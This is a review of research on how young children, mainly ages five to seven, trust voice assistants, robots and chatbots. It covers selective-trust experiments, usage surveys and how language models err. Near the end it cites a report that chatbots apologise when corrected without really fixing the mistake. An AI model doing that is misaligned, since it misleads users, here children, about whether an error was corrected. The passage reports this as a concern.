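# Young children's reliance on conversational AI for answers: trust, social connection and parental supervision

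## How young children decide whom to believe, and how much they use AI

Conversational AI is software that answers questions in ordinary language. The term covers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri, and AI toys, which hold open-ended spoken conversations with a child. Many five-year-olds who cannot yet read can use at least some of these without help, because they can ask their questions aloud.

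Psychologists were studying how children decide which people to believe long before chatbots existed, and research on children and machines builds on that work. The newer research has gaps. Much of it concerns smart speakers or robots older than today's chatbots, and many of the studies tested children aged three or four, or eight and over. Studies often leave out children aged five to seven, who are old enough to ask almost anything but too young to check much of what they hear.

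### Learning from other people's word

A child can find out alone that ice is cold, but she needs other people to learn that the earth goes round the sun, what her grandmother did before she was born, or that the animal next door is called a "dog". Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020) write in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* that young children learn most things by interacting with other people, whether listening to them or watching them. This makes children vulnerable to other people's deception and mistakes.

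In this research, an "informant" is a person or machine that a child can get an answer from, and "epistemic trust" is the child's expectation that an informant will give accurate information. Children can overtrust a source, which means believing it more than its accuracy warrants. They can also doubt a source that is usually right, and a child who doubted everyone would learn very little. Judging whether children trust a machine too much therefore requires knowing how accurate it is.

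Schütte and colleagues report that by the age of three, children who have listened to one consistently accurate speaker and one consistently inaccurate speaker can say which was which. Children seem to start using this knowledge later. *Shall I Trust You?* (2020), by Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, reviews research in which three-year-olds tended to trust an informant who was always accurate but were unforgiving after a mistake. In one experiment it covers, four-year-olds preferred a previously accurate informant, while three-year-olds did not. From about four, children become more flexible, weighing what they can see at the moment together with how reliable the person has been.

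To recognise expertise, children must also work out what each person is good at, because someone can be good at one thing and useless at another. Schütte and colleagues describe an experiment in which preschoolers met one person who named things correctly and another who was physically strong. The children went to the strong person for tasks of strength and to the good namer for words, but only if they had correctly worked out who was good at what. This skill is harder to apply to a chatbot, which answers questions about dinosaurs, spelling and a quarrel at school in the same voice. The chatbot is more reliable on some of these subjects than on others, but its voice gives children little sign of the difference.

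Children must also grasp that someone can sincerely believe, and say, something untrue. Most understand this by around four or five. Psychologists consider it a milestone in "theory of mind", the understanding that other people have thoughts that guide what they do. Di Dio and colleagues treat theory of mind as a precondition for trusting relationships, and they cite evidence that, at least in some cultures, it matters more for selective trust than general mental control does. It keeps developing for years, and nine-year-olds' beliefs about whom to trust still vary with a harder form of it, the ability to work out what one person thinks another person thinks. It is not obvious how far any of this applies to machines, because children learn that people make mistakes when they did not see, forgot or never heard something, and none of those reasons fits a chatbot very well.

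Children also use cues other than accuracy. From the age of four, according to Schütte and colleagues, they favour informants who know more, but also those who are older, stronger, more familiar or nicer. Family history may play a part. Di Dio and colleagues cite work in which securely attached children were more flexible than others in coming to trust reliable strangers. Some of these cues are decent guides among people, since older people usually know more than a preschooler. They can mislead when applied to a product, because a company can make a device friendlier, and months at home can make it familiar, without its answers getting better.

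### The selective trust test

Researchers study all this with a short game. They give a child a reason to prefer one informant and then watch whether the child acts on it. The classic form of the selective trust test, as Schütte and colleagues ran it with five-year-olds, goes like this:

1. The researcher explains that she is building a toy and needs a part with the name "Toma", but does not know which part that is.
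2. On a screen, two women name familiar things. One calls a car a car and a dog a dog. The other calls the car a "ball" and the dog an "apple".
3. Two objects that the child has never seen appear, one beneath each woman. Each woman looks at both objects, points to her own and says that this is the Toma.
4. The researcher checks that the child remembers who said what. Then she asks which one is the Toma and, once the child has chosen, why.

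Toma is a made-up word, so no child can already know what it means, and the women's records of accuracy are the only good reason to prefer one answer. The researchers also varied which actress played the accurate speaker, so that a pleasant face could not explain the result. Children who were guessing would pick the accurate woman's object about half the time. In a series of experiments, groups of preschool children have picked it clearly more often than that, which means they made some use of her record.

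The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has argued that children may produce those results simply by paying more attention to the accurate speaker, because the other woman's words keep clashing with what they see. They would then learn the accurate speaker's new word better without judging either woman's competence.

Schütte and colleagues tested this by reversing the order. Their 42 five-year-olds, all at daycare centres, first heard two women disagree about which object was a "Mido". One of the women then called a baby a "car", an apple a "house", a ball a "dog" and a bicycle a "shoe", while the other named all four correctly. The children therefore had no reason to attend to one woman more than the other when they first heard the word. When asked later which object was the Mido, 69% chose the one the accurate woman had pointed out. In a second test, with both women out of sight and the objects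 on a sheet of paper, 74% chose it. Of the 29 children who chose the accurate woman's object in the first test, 16 explained their choice by saying, in effect, that she had been the reliable one.

The five-year-olds reconsidered what they had heard after learning more about the speaker, which is impressive reasoning for their age. Younger children may not be able to do this. In an earlier experiment by Scofield and Behrend, which Schütte and colleagues discuss, about half of the four-year-olds dropped a word they had learned from a speaker who turned out to be unreliable, as would be expected if they were guessing.

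Eight of the 37 five-year-olds who settled on a single object in the first test still chose the unreliable woman's. Seven children had to watch the opening scene again before they could say which woman had pointed to which object, and the researchers excluded three who could not do so even then. Remembering where information came from is a separate skill, and a child who hears dozens of facts a day from parents, teachers, television and a smart speaker has more to remember than the children in this test did.

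The test also differs from everyday chatbot use, and the difference matters for nearly every study of children and machines. Children in the test can spot the bad informant because they already know what a ball is. A child at home mostly asks about things she doesn't know, so she can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, and there is usually no second informant to contradict the first. Good performance in the test therefore shows that children can use evidence of unreliability when someone presents it to them, but not that they will come across such evidence on their own.

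Researchers have since replaced one or both of the human informants with machines, or designed other games based on the same idea. For instance, Di Dio and colleagues found no substantial overall difference in how much Italian children aged 3 to 9 trusted a person and a small humanoid robot in a guessing game.

### How a chatbot answers, and how it errs

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. They then train it further to favour replies that people rate as helpful and correct. To answer a question, the program computes which word fragments are likely to come next, adds one of them, and repeats this until the answer is complete. An AI toy or the voice mode of a phone app lets the user speak and hear the reply, but it produces the answer in much the same way.

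The program can do all of this without looking up any facts. If a fact appeared many times in the training text, the likely continuation is usually true. If the text contained little on the subject or was contradictory, or if the question itself rests on a mistake ("Why do bats lay eggs?"), the program can still produce a smooth, specific sentence that is false. A chatbot's answer can be fluent but wrong because its fluency comes from the whole of the training text, while its accuracy on a particular point depends on the small part that deals with that point.

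People who are unsure often pause, say "um" or look doubtful, and their listeners notice. A chatbot usually gives wrong answers in the same tone as right ones. Developers have tried to get models to admit uncertainty, and many chatbots now search the web and base their answers on the pages they find. Both measures reduce errors but don't eliminate them, since a web page can be wrong and a chatbot can summarize a correct page inaccurately.

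Current models answer most simple factual questions correctly, so a child is usually right to believe them. But children in the selective trust test favor informants who have been accurate before, so a model's long run of correct answers may also lead them to believe its occasional false ones.

The voice assistants used in most published experiments work differently. The software converts speech into text and matches the request to one of the things it can do, such as setting a timer, playing a song or reading out a passage from an online encyclopedia. When it finds no match, it typically replies that it does not know or did not understand. It can mishear a child or read out the wrong passage, but many of its failures are obvious even to a four-year-old. Amazon and Google have since begun to use language models in their assistants, so the same speaker may now answer quite differently than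 it did in an older study.

A traditional search engine returns a list of pages and leaves the user to choose and judge them, so a child who can't read well needs an adult's help to use it. But the line between search engines and chatbots has blurred. *The Era of Answer Engines*, a discussion paper from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, groups chatbots with the AI summaries now at the top of search results, such as Google's AI Overviews. About 30% of searches show such a summary, according to Ofcom's *From apps to AI search*, and 53% of UK adults see them often, mostly without having looked for them. A parent who looks something up for a six-year-old may well be reading out a language model's answer.

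### How many young children use conversational AI

Few figures exist for children aged five to seven, and the best come from parents in the United States. *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids* (McClain, Sidoti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 3,054 parents of children aged 12 or under, carried out in May 2025 for the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. The breakdown by age comes from Pew's *11% of parents say their child uses a smartwatch*.

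| Child's age | Uses a voice assistant | Uses an AI chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 12% | no figure |
| 2 to 4 | 27% | no figure |
| 5 to 7 | 36% | 3% |
| 8 to 10 | 46% | 7% |
| 11 to 12 | 53% | 15% |

In spring 2025, a child of five to seven was about twelve times as likely to talk to Alexa or Siri as to use something like ChatGPT, so the older experiments with voice assistants are less out of date for this age group than they might seem. The two columns are not strictly comparable, though, because Pew asked whether the child "ever uses or interacts with" a voice assistant, even just to play music, but only whether the child "ever uses" a chatbot. Parents answered as far as they knew, and some told Pew that they were not sure or did not know what a chatbot was. A parent can also miss a chatbot inside a toy or a homework app, so the 3% is probably too low.

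Another American survey, Common Sense Media's *Digital Childhood Starts at Age Two* (2025), found a much higher figure than Pew's. Nearly a third of parents of children aged 0 to 8 told the non-profit, which studies children's media, that their child had used AI for school-related learning. For ages five to eight the share was nearly 40%, according to Axios' *Study zeroes in on AI's youngest users* (2025). Growth over time cannot explain the higher figure, because Common Sense Media surveyed its 1,578 parents in August 2024, nine months before Pew.

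The difference in wording can probably explain the gap between the two surveys' figures. Common Sense Media counted any app or device "with AI" that a child had used to learn. A parent might reasonably include a reading app that adjusts its difficulty, or a smart speaker that answers a spelling question. Pew named ChatGPT and Gemini as examples, so its figure is the better guide to the share of young children who ask chatbots questions. Common Sense Media's 40% is better read as the share whose parents believe they have used some kind of AI to learn. In the same survey, 61% of parents said that AI had made no difference to their child's critical thinking.

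Surveys have grouped these technologies together for some time. In early 2024, the Digital Wellness Lab (2024) at Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of nearly 1,500 parents of children aged 3 to 12 that covered both voice assistants and newer generative AI such as ChatGPT. In Britain, a 2023 Ofcom study found that 40% of online children aged 7 to 12 used generative AI, according to The Independent's *Young people the biggest users of generative AI, Ofcom study shows*. This category is wider than chatbots because it also includes programs that make pictures.

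The 2026 figures concern older children. Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026), published in May, found that 56% of UK children aged 8 to 17 had used AI for at least one activity, rising to 66% of those aged 16 and 17. In June, Common Sense Media published its first census of AI use among young people aged 9 to 17, which described them as already deeply engaged with AI but largely on their own in working out how to use it responsibly.

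On 24 November Ofcom released a higher British number: 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Secondary reports differ on which ages this covers. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), from Children of the Digital Age, says internet users aged 8 to 17, based on a survey of 2,004 children and their parents in August and September. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* says ages 11 to 17, compared with 64% of adults. The headline of Ofcom's own announcement, *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), doesn't specify an age range, so the question is unresolved. The age range affects how fast use seems to be growing. If the 81% covers ages 8 to 17, it is well above May's 56% for the same ages, though the questions differed. If it starts at 11, part of the gap comes from leaving out the youngest children. On either reading,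 about a third of the children who use chatbots do so daily. The most common reason for using them is schoolwork, and only 9% use them for company.

Children do not seem to become much more suspicious of AI as they get older. Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) reports that few of the children in its research questioned the accuracy of AI tools, and that 40% of AI users aged 13 to 17 would trust an AI-generated news article at least as much as one by a human writer. Prothero's *Kids Are Turning to AI Before Adults for Homework Help* (2026) reports that nearly a quarter of those aged 9 to 17 in Common Sense Media's June survey said they would take a homework question to a chatbot before a trusted adult. These children can read and could in principle check an answer elsewhere.

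Pew's 3%, from May 2025, is the latest figure found for ages five to seven. *AI and Parenting*, a 2026 American survey by the Chicago hospital Lurie Children's, reported that 34% of parents said their children used AI tools, toys or chatbots. The average starting age in those families was 10, but this can mislead because older children could not have started with ChatGPT before OpenAI released it in late 2022, when a child who is now 15 was already about 11. Today's six-year-olds have had chatbots around them since they were toddlers, and 93% of British children go online by the age of six or seven. Young children's use of chatbots has very likely risen since Pew's survey, but the size of the increase is unknown.

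## Voice assistant, teacher or another child

In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 310 American children aged 4 to 6 a selective trust test, in which children choose between two informants. In one experiment, 143 children chose between a voice assistant and another child. In the other, 167 chose between the assistant and a teacher. Most children preferred the assistant in both experiments, and they tended to rate it as good at explaining even when its answers explained nothing.

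Haber and colleagues conclude that young children overlook a poor explanation from a machine but might judge a person less favorably for giving one. Their data support this less strongly than their wording suggests, and other researchers have found that some children would rather believe a person than a machine.

### Five questions about science

The children took part over Zoom, with a parent in the room who had agreed to keep quiet. The experimenter described voice assistants as speakers that respond to voice and can answer questions, showed pictures of Alexa, Siri and Google Home, and asked which one the child knew most about. That device became the machine in the test. The human was a picture of either "a child like you" or a teacher from the child's school.

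The study covered five topics: how aeroplanes fly, why lights come on, how fish breathe under water, why it rains, and why trees and flowers grow. For each topic, the experimenter first asked whom the child would rather ask, then read out an explanation from each informant and asked which one the child liked.

One of the two explanations was always circular, meaning that it only restated the question. When the question was why lights turn on when you flip the switch, the circular explanation was "because the switch is turned on, and it gives us light", and the noncircular one was "because the circuit is complete, and electricity flows to turn on the light". The circular explanation is true, but a child who has flipped a switch already knows it. Half the children always heard the noncircular explanation from the assistant, and the other half from the human. Haber and colleagues cite earlier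 experiments with human speakers, in which children preferred noncircular explanations from about age four.

After the five topics, the experimenter asked whether each informant had been "very good or not very good" at explaining, and which was better at answering science questions.

| What the experimenter asked | Assistant or another child | Assistant or teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Whom would you ask? | Assistant | Assistant |
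| Whose explanation do you like? | Assistant | Assistant |
| Was the assistant good at explaining? | Yes, even when circular | Yes, even when circular |
| Was the human good at explaining? | Evenly split, even when noncircular | Yes when noncircular, evenly split when circular |
| Who is better at science questions? | Assistant, whoever gave the noncircular explanations | Assistant when its explanations were noncircular, evenly split when the teacher's were |

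For these choices, the paper gives significance tests instead of the number of children who chose each informant, but the tests imply minimum shares. Haber and colleagues counted a child as preferring the assistant if she picked it on at least three of the five topics. They could classify 142 children in the first experiment. If each child had been equally likely to prefer either informant, a split of 87 to 55 or wider would have come up less than one time in a hundred, and the actual split was at least that wide. So at least 61% of the children leaned towards the assistant over another child. The same calculation gives at least 63% who leaned towards it over the teacher. The true shares could be a good deal higher. However, a child who chose the assistant three times and the teacher twice counts the same as one who never chose the teacher.

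In the teacher experiment, 58 children (35%) explained their choice of whom to ask by what that informant knew, as in "Because Alexa knows a lot." When they chose between the two explanations, only 17 (10%) mentioned knowledge, 12 (7%) said the explanation was correct and 4 (2%) said it made sense, while 52 (31%) didn't know why they had chosen it. When the alternative was another child, 41 of 143 (29%) cited knowledge in choosing whom to ask, and 13 (9%) in choosing an explanation. These counts include the children who chose the human. Many of the children seemingly arrived with an opinion about who knows things, and few could say what made one explanation better than another, though a four-year-old may notice a difference that she can't put into words.

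A child can prefer the assistant without overtrusting it. Alexa is much more likely than another five-year-old to be right about how fish breathe, and a child who has worked that out has learned something useful. Continuing to prefer the assistant despite a visible reason not to would be a better sign of overtrust, and Haber and colleagues used the circular explanations to give children such a reason.

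### Whether children notice a bad explanation

The ratings are the best evidence for a double standard. Most children who heard five circular explanations from the assistant still rated it as good at explaining, while those who heard the same five from the teacher split about evenly on the teacher's ability. Both groups heard the explanations in the experimenter's voice, so the only difference was the supposed source.

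Haber and colleagues offer a plausible account of this. When a person gives a circular explanation, listeners take it as a hint that the person doesn't really know. Children may think of the assistant as a tool for fetching information, in which case they wouldn't judge its knowledge by a weak answer. Children also often see adults ask these devices questions, but seldom see an adult challenge the answers.

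The ratings of the other child split evenly whether that child's explanations were circular or not. This doesn't fit so well with the idea that children judge people by their explanations and machines by their reputation, because a child who explained things properly should then have been rated well. Preschoolers may not expect each other to know much science.

A bigger problem with the choices between explanations is that Haber and colleagues looked for an effect of quality separately among the children who sided with the assistant and those who sided with the teacher, although every child had to pick one or the other. Each child whom a good explanation drew to the teacher therefore reduced the number who sided with the assistant. This affects their suggestion that children use explanation quality to judge people but may not use it to judge machines, which they based on finding an effect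 on the first topic only among the children who sided with the teacher.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose 100 children hear each version, and 80 side with the assistant when its explanation is good, but only 62 when it is circular. The remaining 20 and 38 children side with the teacher. Among the assistant's 142 supporters, a difference of 18 could easily be chance. Among the teacher's 58, the same difference is too large to attribute to chance. A test of this kind can therefore detect an effect for the less popular informant and miss the same effect for the more popular one.

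In the teacher experiment, the quality of both the teacher's and the assistant's explanations affected children's choices across the five topics. Children who preferred the assistant's explanations were disproportionately from the group that heard noncircular ones from it. Quality also seems to have affected whom children wanted to ask. More of them chose the teacher across the five topics when the teacher's explanations were noncircular, presumably because they had heard the earlier explanations by the time they chose again. When the teacher explained well and the assistant didn't, the assistant lost its lead on who was better at science, but about half the children still named it after five circular explanations, which is a lot.

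Work on younger children suggests the opposite. *Living in a digital ecology* (Geng, Zeng and Huang, 2025) found that Chinese preschoolers, mostly aged three and four, judged voice assistants by their past accuracy but kept trusting people who had been wrong.

Haber and colleagues also report that, over the five topics, six-year-olds leaned more towards the teacher than four-year-olds did. The paper's figures don't support this, so they aren't evidence that children grow out of preferring the assistant as they start school. They put a six-year-old's odds of preferring the assistant's explanations at 0.85 times a four-year-old's, but the margin of error runs from 0.35 to 2.09, so the odds could be about twice as high. The same three numbers also appear in the results of the experiment with another child, so there may be a copying error. On the first explanation alone, six-year-olds' estimated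 odds of siding with the assistant were about double those of four-year-olds, but that margin of error also includes no difference.

Some of the assistant's popularity may come from how the study was set up. Children knew the product by name, and the experimenter had just introduced it as something that answers questions, but the teacher was only a picture of a stranger. Haber and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance and add that children may have guessed the study was about the devices and felt they should choose them.

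Another difficulty is that asking children "Do you like what Alexa or your teacher said?" is not quite the same as asking who is right. A child can like an explanation without relying on it. The explanations also varied in content and difficulty. The circular one about aeroplanes, that they go fast enough to stay in the air, includes some physics, while the noncircular one about fish involves gills dissolving oxygen into the blood, which may be hard for a four-year-old to follow. None of the five circular explanations was false, so a child who accepted them all would not have learned anything incorrect.

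It is hard to say how much of the preference comes from familiarity. In a study of children aged 4 to 8 on the programme of the Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD), the younger children were warier of unfamiliar search engines than of familiar ones, while the older children trusted both equally. But Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2022), in *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants*, used an assistant that was new to all the children and found that having a voice assistant at home made no difference to whether they turned to the machine or the person. Familiarity with a particular brand may matter more than general experience of the technology.

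### A real speaker and a real person

A smaller experiment had already addressed some of these problems. *Children prefer to learn from smart devices, but do not trust them* (Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) put each of 30 American children aged 5 and 6 in a room with a working Amazon Echo and a real person, Sami. The child greeted both and asked each a question. The experimenter then handed the child a picture of an animal that few children know, such as a tarsier or an okapi, and asked which of the two the child would like to ask about where it came from. Both gave answers, which always differed. For the tarsier, the Echo's answer was the Philippines and Asia, while Sami's was Alaska and Antarctica. The experimenter repeated both answers and asked where the child thought tarsiers were from.

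This is a better measure of belief than asking what a child likes. Wojcik and colleagues predicted that the children would favour the person, because children generally prefer informants who resemble them. Instead, the children chose to ask the Echo roughly 70% of the time, as estimated by the statistical model. They believed the Echo over the person roughly 60% of the time, which is too close to half to count as a preference in a group of 30.

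Wojcik and colleagues suggest that children may turn to the device because it is new and fun to talk to, rather than because they think it is the most reliable source. That could be right, but an experiment with 30 children can easily miss a modest preference, and 60% is not far below the minimum shares in the much larger experiments by Haber and colleagues. The two sets of results are probably closer than the papers' titles suggest.

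The studies differ more in the social situation. Wojcik and colleagues point out that a child may have felt it would be rude to disbelieve Sami, who was in the room, whereas the Echo had no feelings to hurt. A child wouldn't feel that pressure from a picture of a teacher on a Zoom call, and a six-year-old alone with a speaker at home wouldn't feel it either. If politeness kept children from believing the device in the laboratory, they may believe it more readily at home, at least until a parent contradicts it.

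### When the rival is "the internet"

*Who do I believe?* (Wang, Tong and Danovitch, 2019) reports a contrary result from China. The study compared children's trust in the internet, a teacher and other children. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why kids don't trust Alexa*, children aged five to eight heard conflicting answers to questions such as how many days Mars takes to go round the sun. The internet's answer was 600 and the teacher's was 700, which is closer to the correct figure of 687. The children overwhelmingly trusted the teacher. They also preferred other children's answers to the internet's, even though they knew their friends had no more knowledge than they did.

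Journalists quickly turned this into a finding about voice assistants. iPhone in Canada's *Study Shows Kids are Skeptical About Amazon Alexa's Answers* attributed the 600-day answer to a voice assistant and reported that the children preferred their teacher to Alexa. But the children had been choosing between people and "the internet", which has no voice or name, and which a five-year-old who can't read has probably never consulted alone. Danovitch thinks young children distrust the internet because it is so hard to picture. She told MIT Technology Review that this applies to voice assistants too, and that her own son thought a tiny woman called Alexa lived in the kitchen, although a child who believes that does at least have somebody to ask.

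Both groups heard questions about science, so the kind of question can't explain why these children sided with the teacher and the American children sided with the assistant. Nationality alone can't explain it either. In *3- to 6-Year-Old Children's Epistemic Trust in Intelligent Voice Assistants*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested 90 Chinese kindergarten children aged 4 to 6, who overall preferred Xiaoai, the voice assistant in a Xiaomi smart speaker, to a woman called Yuanyuan. The experimenter played recorded videos of both, timed so that they seemed to respond to the child. Six-year-olds trusted the speaker somewhat more than four- and five-year-olds did, and adults trusted it much more than children of any age did.

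The results most likely differ because the studies compared different sources. Children may trust a talking speaker with a name more than an abstract internet, and their own teacher more than a woman in a video. If so, Haber and colleagues' result comparing the assistant with a teacher is the surprising one, and the most likely to shrink if a researcher used the child's actual teacher.

Changes between 2019 and 2026 may also have played a part, although Wojcik and colleagues had set a September 2019 deadline for testing, and the children they saw already preferred to ask the Echo. Age may matter as well. Haber and colleagues cite work in which children became more inclined to believe Google over a teacher between the ages of four and eight.

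### What the question is about

Voice assistants are well suited to answering science questions. Children can also ask them what a friend would like for a birthday present, but a person is a better source for that. Most of what young children ask seems to be factual. Haber and colleagues describe a study in which 18 families with children aged 5 and 6 received an Alexa speaker. Science and technology made up 24% of the children's questions, practical matters such as the weather and directions 18%, and personal information 9%.

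Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch directly tested whether children's trust depends on the type of question. Each of their two studies involved 40 children aged 4 to 5 and 40 aged 7 to 8, mostly from white, upper-middle-class American families. The children interacted with a new voice assistant and with a person the experimenter introduced as her friend. Some questions were about facts and others about the experimenter.

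In one study the children heard answers from both the assistant and the friend, and in the other they chose which one to ask. In both studies, the older children distinguished between the two informants much more sharply than the younger ones did, relying more on the assistant for facts and more on the friend for personal information. Believing an informant's statement also made the children more likely to remember it later.

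*Is the Device Always Right?* (Girouard, 2021), a conference summary of the research, reports that the younger children, aged four and five, trusted the assistant to supply personal information about the researcher, although the device had only just been brought into the room and could not have had that information. They also credited the assistant with more human-like qualities than the older children did, so they may have supposed that it knew her as a friend would.

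Between the ages of five and seven, children start to realize that a device that can answer questions about volcanoes may not be able to answer questions about the person standing next to it. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch did not test six-year-olds, so their studies can't show when in that range the change happens.

Li and colleagues did test six-year-olds, but with a weaker contrast between "natural" and "social" questions. For the natural questions, the children had to learn the names of invented objects. For the social ones, they had to learn how to behave at an imaginary people's festival, such as what to wear. Children and adults were slightly more inclined to ask the speaker about objects than about customs, but the difference only just reached statistical significance. The kind of question had no detectable effect on whom they believed. In the abstract, Li and colleagues nonetheless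 state that children trusted assistants more in the natural domain.

The two results can be reconciled, because a person has an advantage over a machine on a social question only when that person is in a position to know the answer. The experimenter's friend had an obvious reason to know things about her, but Yuanyuan was no better placed than a smart speaker to know the customs of an invented people. If children consider this by seven or eight, they are doing something more sophisticated than preferring people for social questions and machines for factual ones.

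A later study is consistent with this. In *Children's trust in Google's ability to answer questions*, Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2025) asked 164 children aged 7 to 10 whether Google or a person would better answer questions about past, present and future events. Children of every age preferred Google for questions about the past, and older children trusted it more than younger ones did on current events. The children doubted that either Google or a person could predict the future, but still thought Google would do better. Many explained that Google has access to a great deal of information, which is a good reason to trust it about past events but a poor reason to trust its predictions.

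Questions about a child's own health are partly factual and partly personal. They are also the only kind for which researchers have asked children to choose between a human and something called a "chatbot", so far only in preliminary work. *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, which Murugavel and Girouard presented at a student research symposium at the University of Michigan, reports interviews with 125 children aged 7 to 14. The children saw pairs of possible informants and picked the one they would rather ask about their own health. They chose the doctor over the chatbot by 122 to 3, and an unspecified "grownup" over the chatbot by 75 to 50.

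Murugavel and Girouard conclude that children prefer humans to chatbots for health questions, but in their results expertise seems to matter more than being human. Children chose a doctor over an ordinary grown-up by 120 to 5, almost as wide a margin as over the chatbot. Two in five said they would ask a chatbot about their own health before a grown-up, but the grown-up was unspecified, and they might answer differently about their mother. When children explained their choice between the grown-up and the chatbot, 38% of their reasons concerned the source's credibility and 19% their comfort or relationship with a person.

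These children were older than those in the voice assistant experiments, and trust may not move in one direction with age. The podcast Parenting Understood (2025) summarises Girouard-Hallam's research as showing an upside-down U: young children are sceptical of technology, trust it most at about seven to ten, and then grow more discerning. The rise between four and six in Li and colleagues' data fits the start of that curve, but Haber and colleagues' finding that four-year-olds already preferred the assistant does not. At five to seven, a child's trust could still be rising or be near its peak, probably depending on the device and the question.

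### Real chatbots and children under eight

There appears to be no published experiment in which children aged five to seven choose between a working chatbot and a person. The Michigan children responded to the idea of a chatbot and never heard a chatbot answer. *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots* (Kupelian and Girouard-Hallam, 2025), an earlier poster from the same university, likewise describes interviews with children aged 7 to 14.

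Studies in which children handle the technology also recruit children who are too old. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) studied 8- to 18-year-olds who built their own chatbots. Those aged 8 to 13 made their chatbots sound more confident and cared more about friendliness, while the teenagers wanted theirs to admit their limits. The middle-school students also trusted their chatbots more than the quality of the designs justified. If eleven-year-olds associate trustworthiness with a confident, friendly manner, six-year-olds probably do too, but no one has tested this.

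Harvard Learn Lab's *Science and Curiosity with AI* may be the closest thing to a suitable study. Participating families have a child ask questions of Curio the Catbot, an app designed for children, several times a week for two weeks. Researchers interview the child about AI before and after. The study should show how children use a chatbot at home, though the announced plan doesn't include a human informant as an alternative to the chatbot.

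Results from older voice assistants may not apply to chatbots. Seven-year-olds may have learned to take personal questions to people partly because their devices answered such questions badly or not at all. A chatbot will discuss a falling-out with a friend, and it can draw on what the child has told it about the friend. Children who grow up with chatbots may therefore start to separate questions for machines from questions for people at a later age, or may separate them differently.

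Current chatbots also change the quality of the explanations children get. When a child asks why the light comes on, a chatbot will normally mention the circuit and the electricity, in words a five-year-old can follow. It would do as well as a good teacher on the test that Haber and colleagues used. Its errors are more likely to be false but noncircular explanations, which neither of their experiments included.

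## When the machine gives a wrong answer

Most children aged four to seven stop following a talking partner, human or robot, after it makes two mistakes in a row, and they do so at least as quickly as adults do. This is good evidence that young children don't think machines are infallible. But in nearly all experiments on this subject, as in the selective trust test, children could tell that an answer was wrong, either because they already knew the right one or because someone told them.

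Most of these experiments used small humanoid robots that spoke scripted lines. The experiments are still primary evidence of how children react when something that talks to them is wrong, although the robots are outdated as AI systems and can't show how often today's chatbots make mistakes.

### Four right answers, then four wrong ones

Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024), in *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, had 168 American children aged 4 to 7 play a word-guessing game over Zoom. Each child had one partner, either a young woman called Anne or a robot called Nao, which is 58 centimetres tall and has a head, arms and legs. The experimenter did not say how much the partner knew. Each of the eight rounds went like this:

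1. An unfamiliar object appears on the screen with three invented names, such as "blap", "lorp" and "tunk".
2. The partner says which name it thinks is right.
3. The child picks one of the three names.
4. A bell or a buzzer sounds, and the experimenter tells the child who was right and who was wrong.

The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. After each wrong answer, a third of the children heard the partner say "oops I made a mistake". Another third heard this followed by "I am so sorry". For the rest, the partner pointed and said "ha ha I told you the wrong one". The two kinds of partner and three reactions made six groups of 28 children. A child showed trust by picking the partner's name for the object. A child who ignored the partner would pick that name about a third of the time.

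Another 168 people, all adults, played the same game online. The ranges in the table run from the least to the most trusting of the six groups.

| Round | Partner's record so far | Children who followed the partner | Adults who followed the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 61% (woman), 62% (robot) | 82% (woman), 80% (robot) |
| 6 | 4 right, 1 wrong | 57–68% | 75–96% |
| 7 | 4 right, 2 wrong | 7–43% | 39–64% |
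| 8 | 4 right, 3 wrong | 11–25% | 32–46% |

Most children trusted a robot they had only just met, and most still trusted it after one mistake. After a second mistake, they followed it about as often as if they were guessing. Only the woman who gloated was followed clearly less often than that, by 2 of the 28 children in her group in round 7.

Older children trusted their partners less throughout. Even while the partner was still giving right answers, the odds that a child followed it fell by about a quarter with each extra year of age. Flanagan and colleagues compared children with adults by how far each player's trust fell between the first five rounds and the last three. It fell by 33 percentage points among adults and by 45 among six- and seven-year-olds. The drop among four- and five-year-olds did not differ reliably from that of either group, but in the round-by-round analysis they followed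 a wrong partner more than older children did.

Flanagan and colleagues found that children who have just started school are quick to give up on a partner who gets things wrong, whether the partner is a person or a machine. The kind of partner made no overall difference to children or adults. Although the paper's title is about robots, its comparison of children with adults pools the players who had a robot partner with those who had a woman. The researchers suggest that children of this age take a word game seriously because they are learning to read and adults are assessing them, but the study did not test this.

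Girouard-Hallam's research suggested nearly the opposite pattern, with trust in technology peaking at about seven to ten. That work mostly concerned the reputation of familiar technology, whereas these children were judging an unfamiliar robot by its answers. A seven-year-old could think highly of Google and still stop trusting a robot that has just been wrong twice.

More scepticism does not always mean better judgement. The partner had been right in four of the six rounds before round 7, so a player who expected that record to continue should still have followed the partner rather than guessed, since guessing would succeed only a third of the time. Rejecting the partner's answers worked well in this game because its accuracy never recovered. The game also counted either of the other two names as correct, so any child who refused the wrong answer automatically got a right one, whereas a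 child who rejects a false answer at home still has to find the correct one.

Among six- and seven-year-olds, the odds of following the robot that apologised were about three times the odds of following the woman who apologised. Flanagan and colleagues think that older children hear a person's apology as good manners, but are surprised by a robot's and take it as sincere. This is the least certain result in the study, because the margin of error runs from almost no difference to a tenfold one and the researchers had originally planned a different analysis.

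Chatbots apologise readily, which could be a worry with young children. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), which examines university students' experiences of AI errors, describes chatbots that apologise when a student corrects them but don't really fix the mistake. A seven-year-old might take such an apology as a promise to do better.

### Do children forgive people more than robots?

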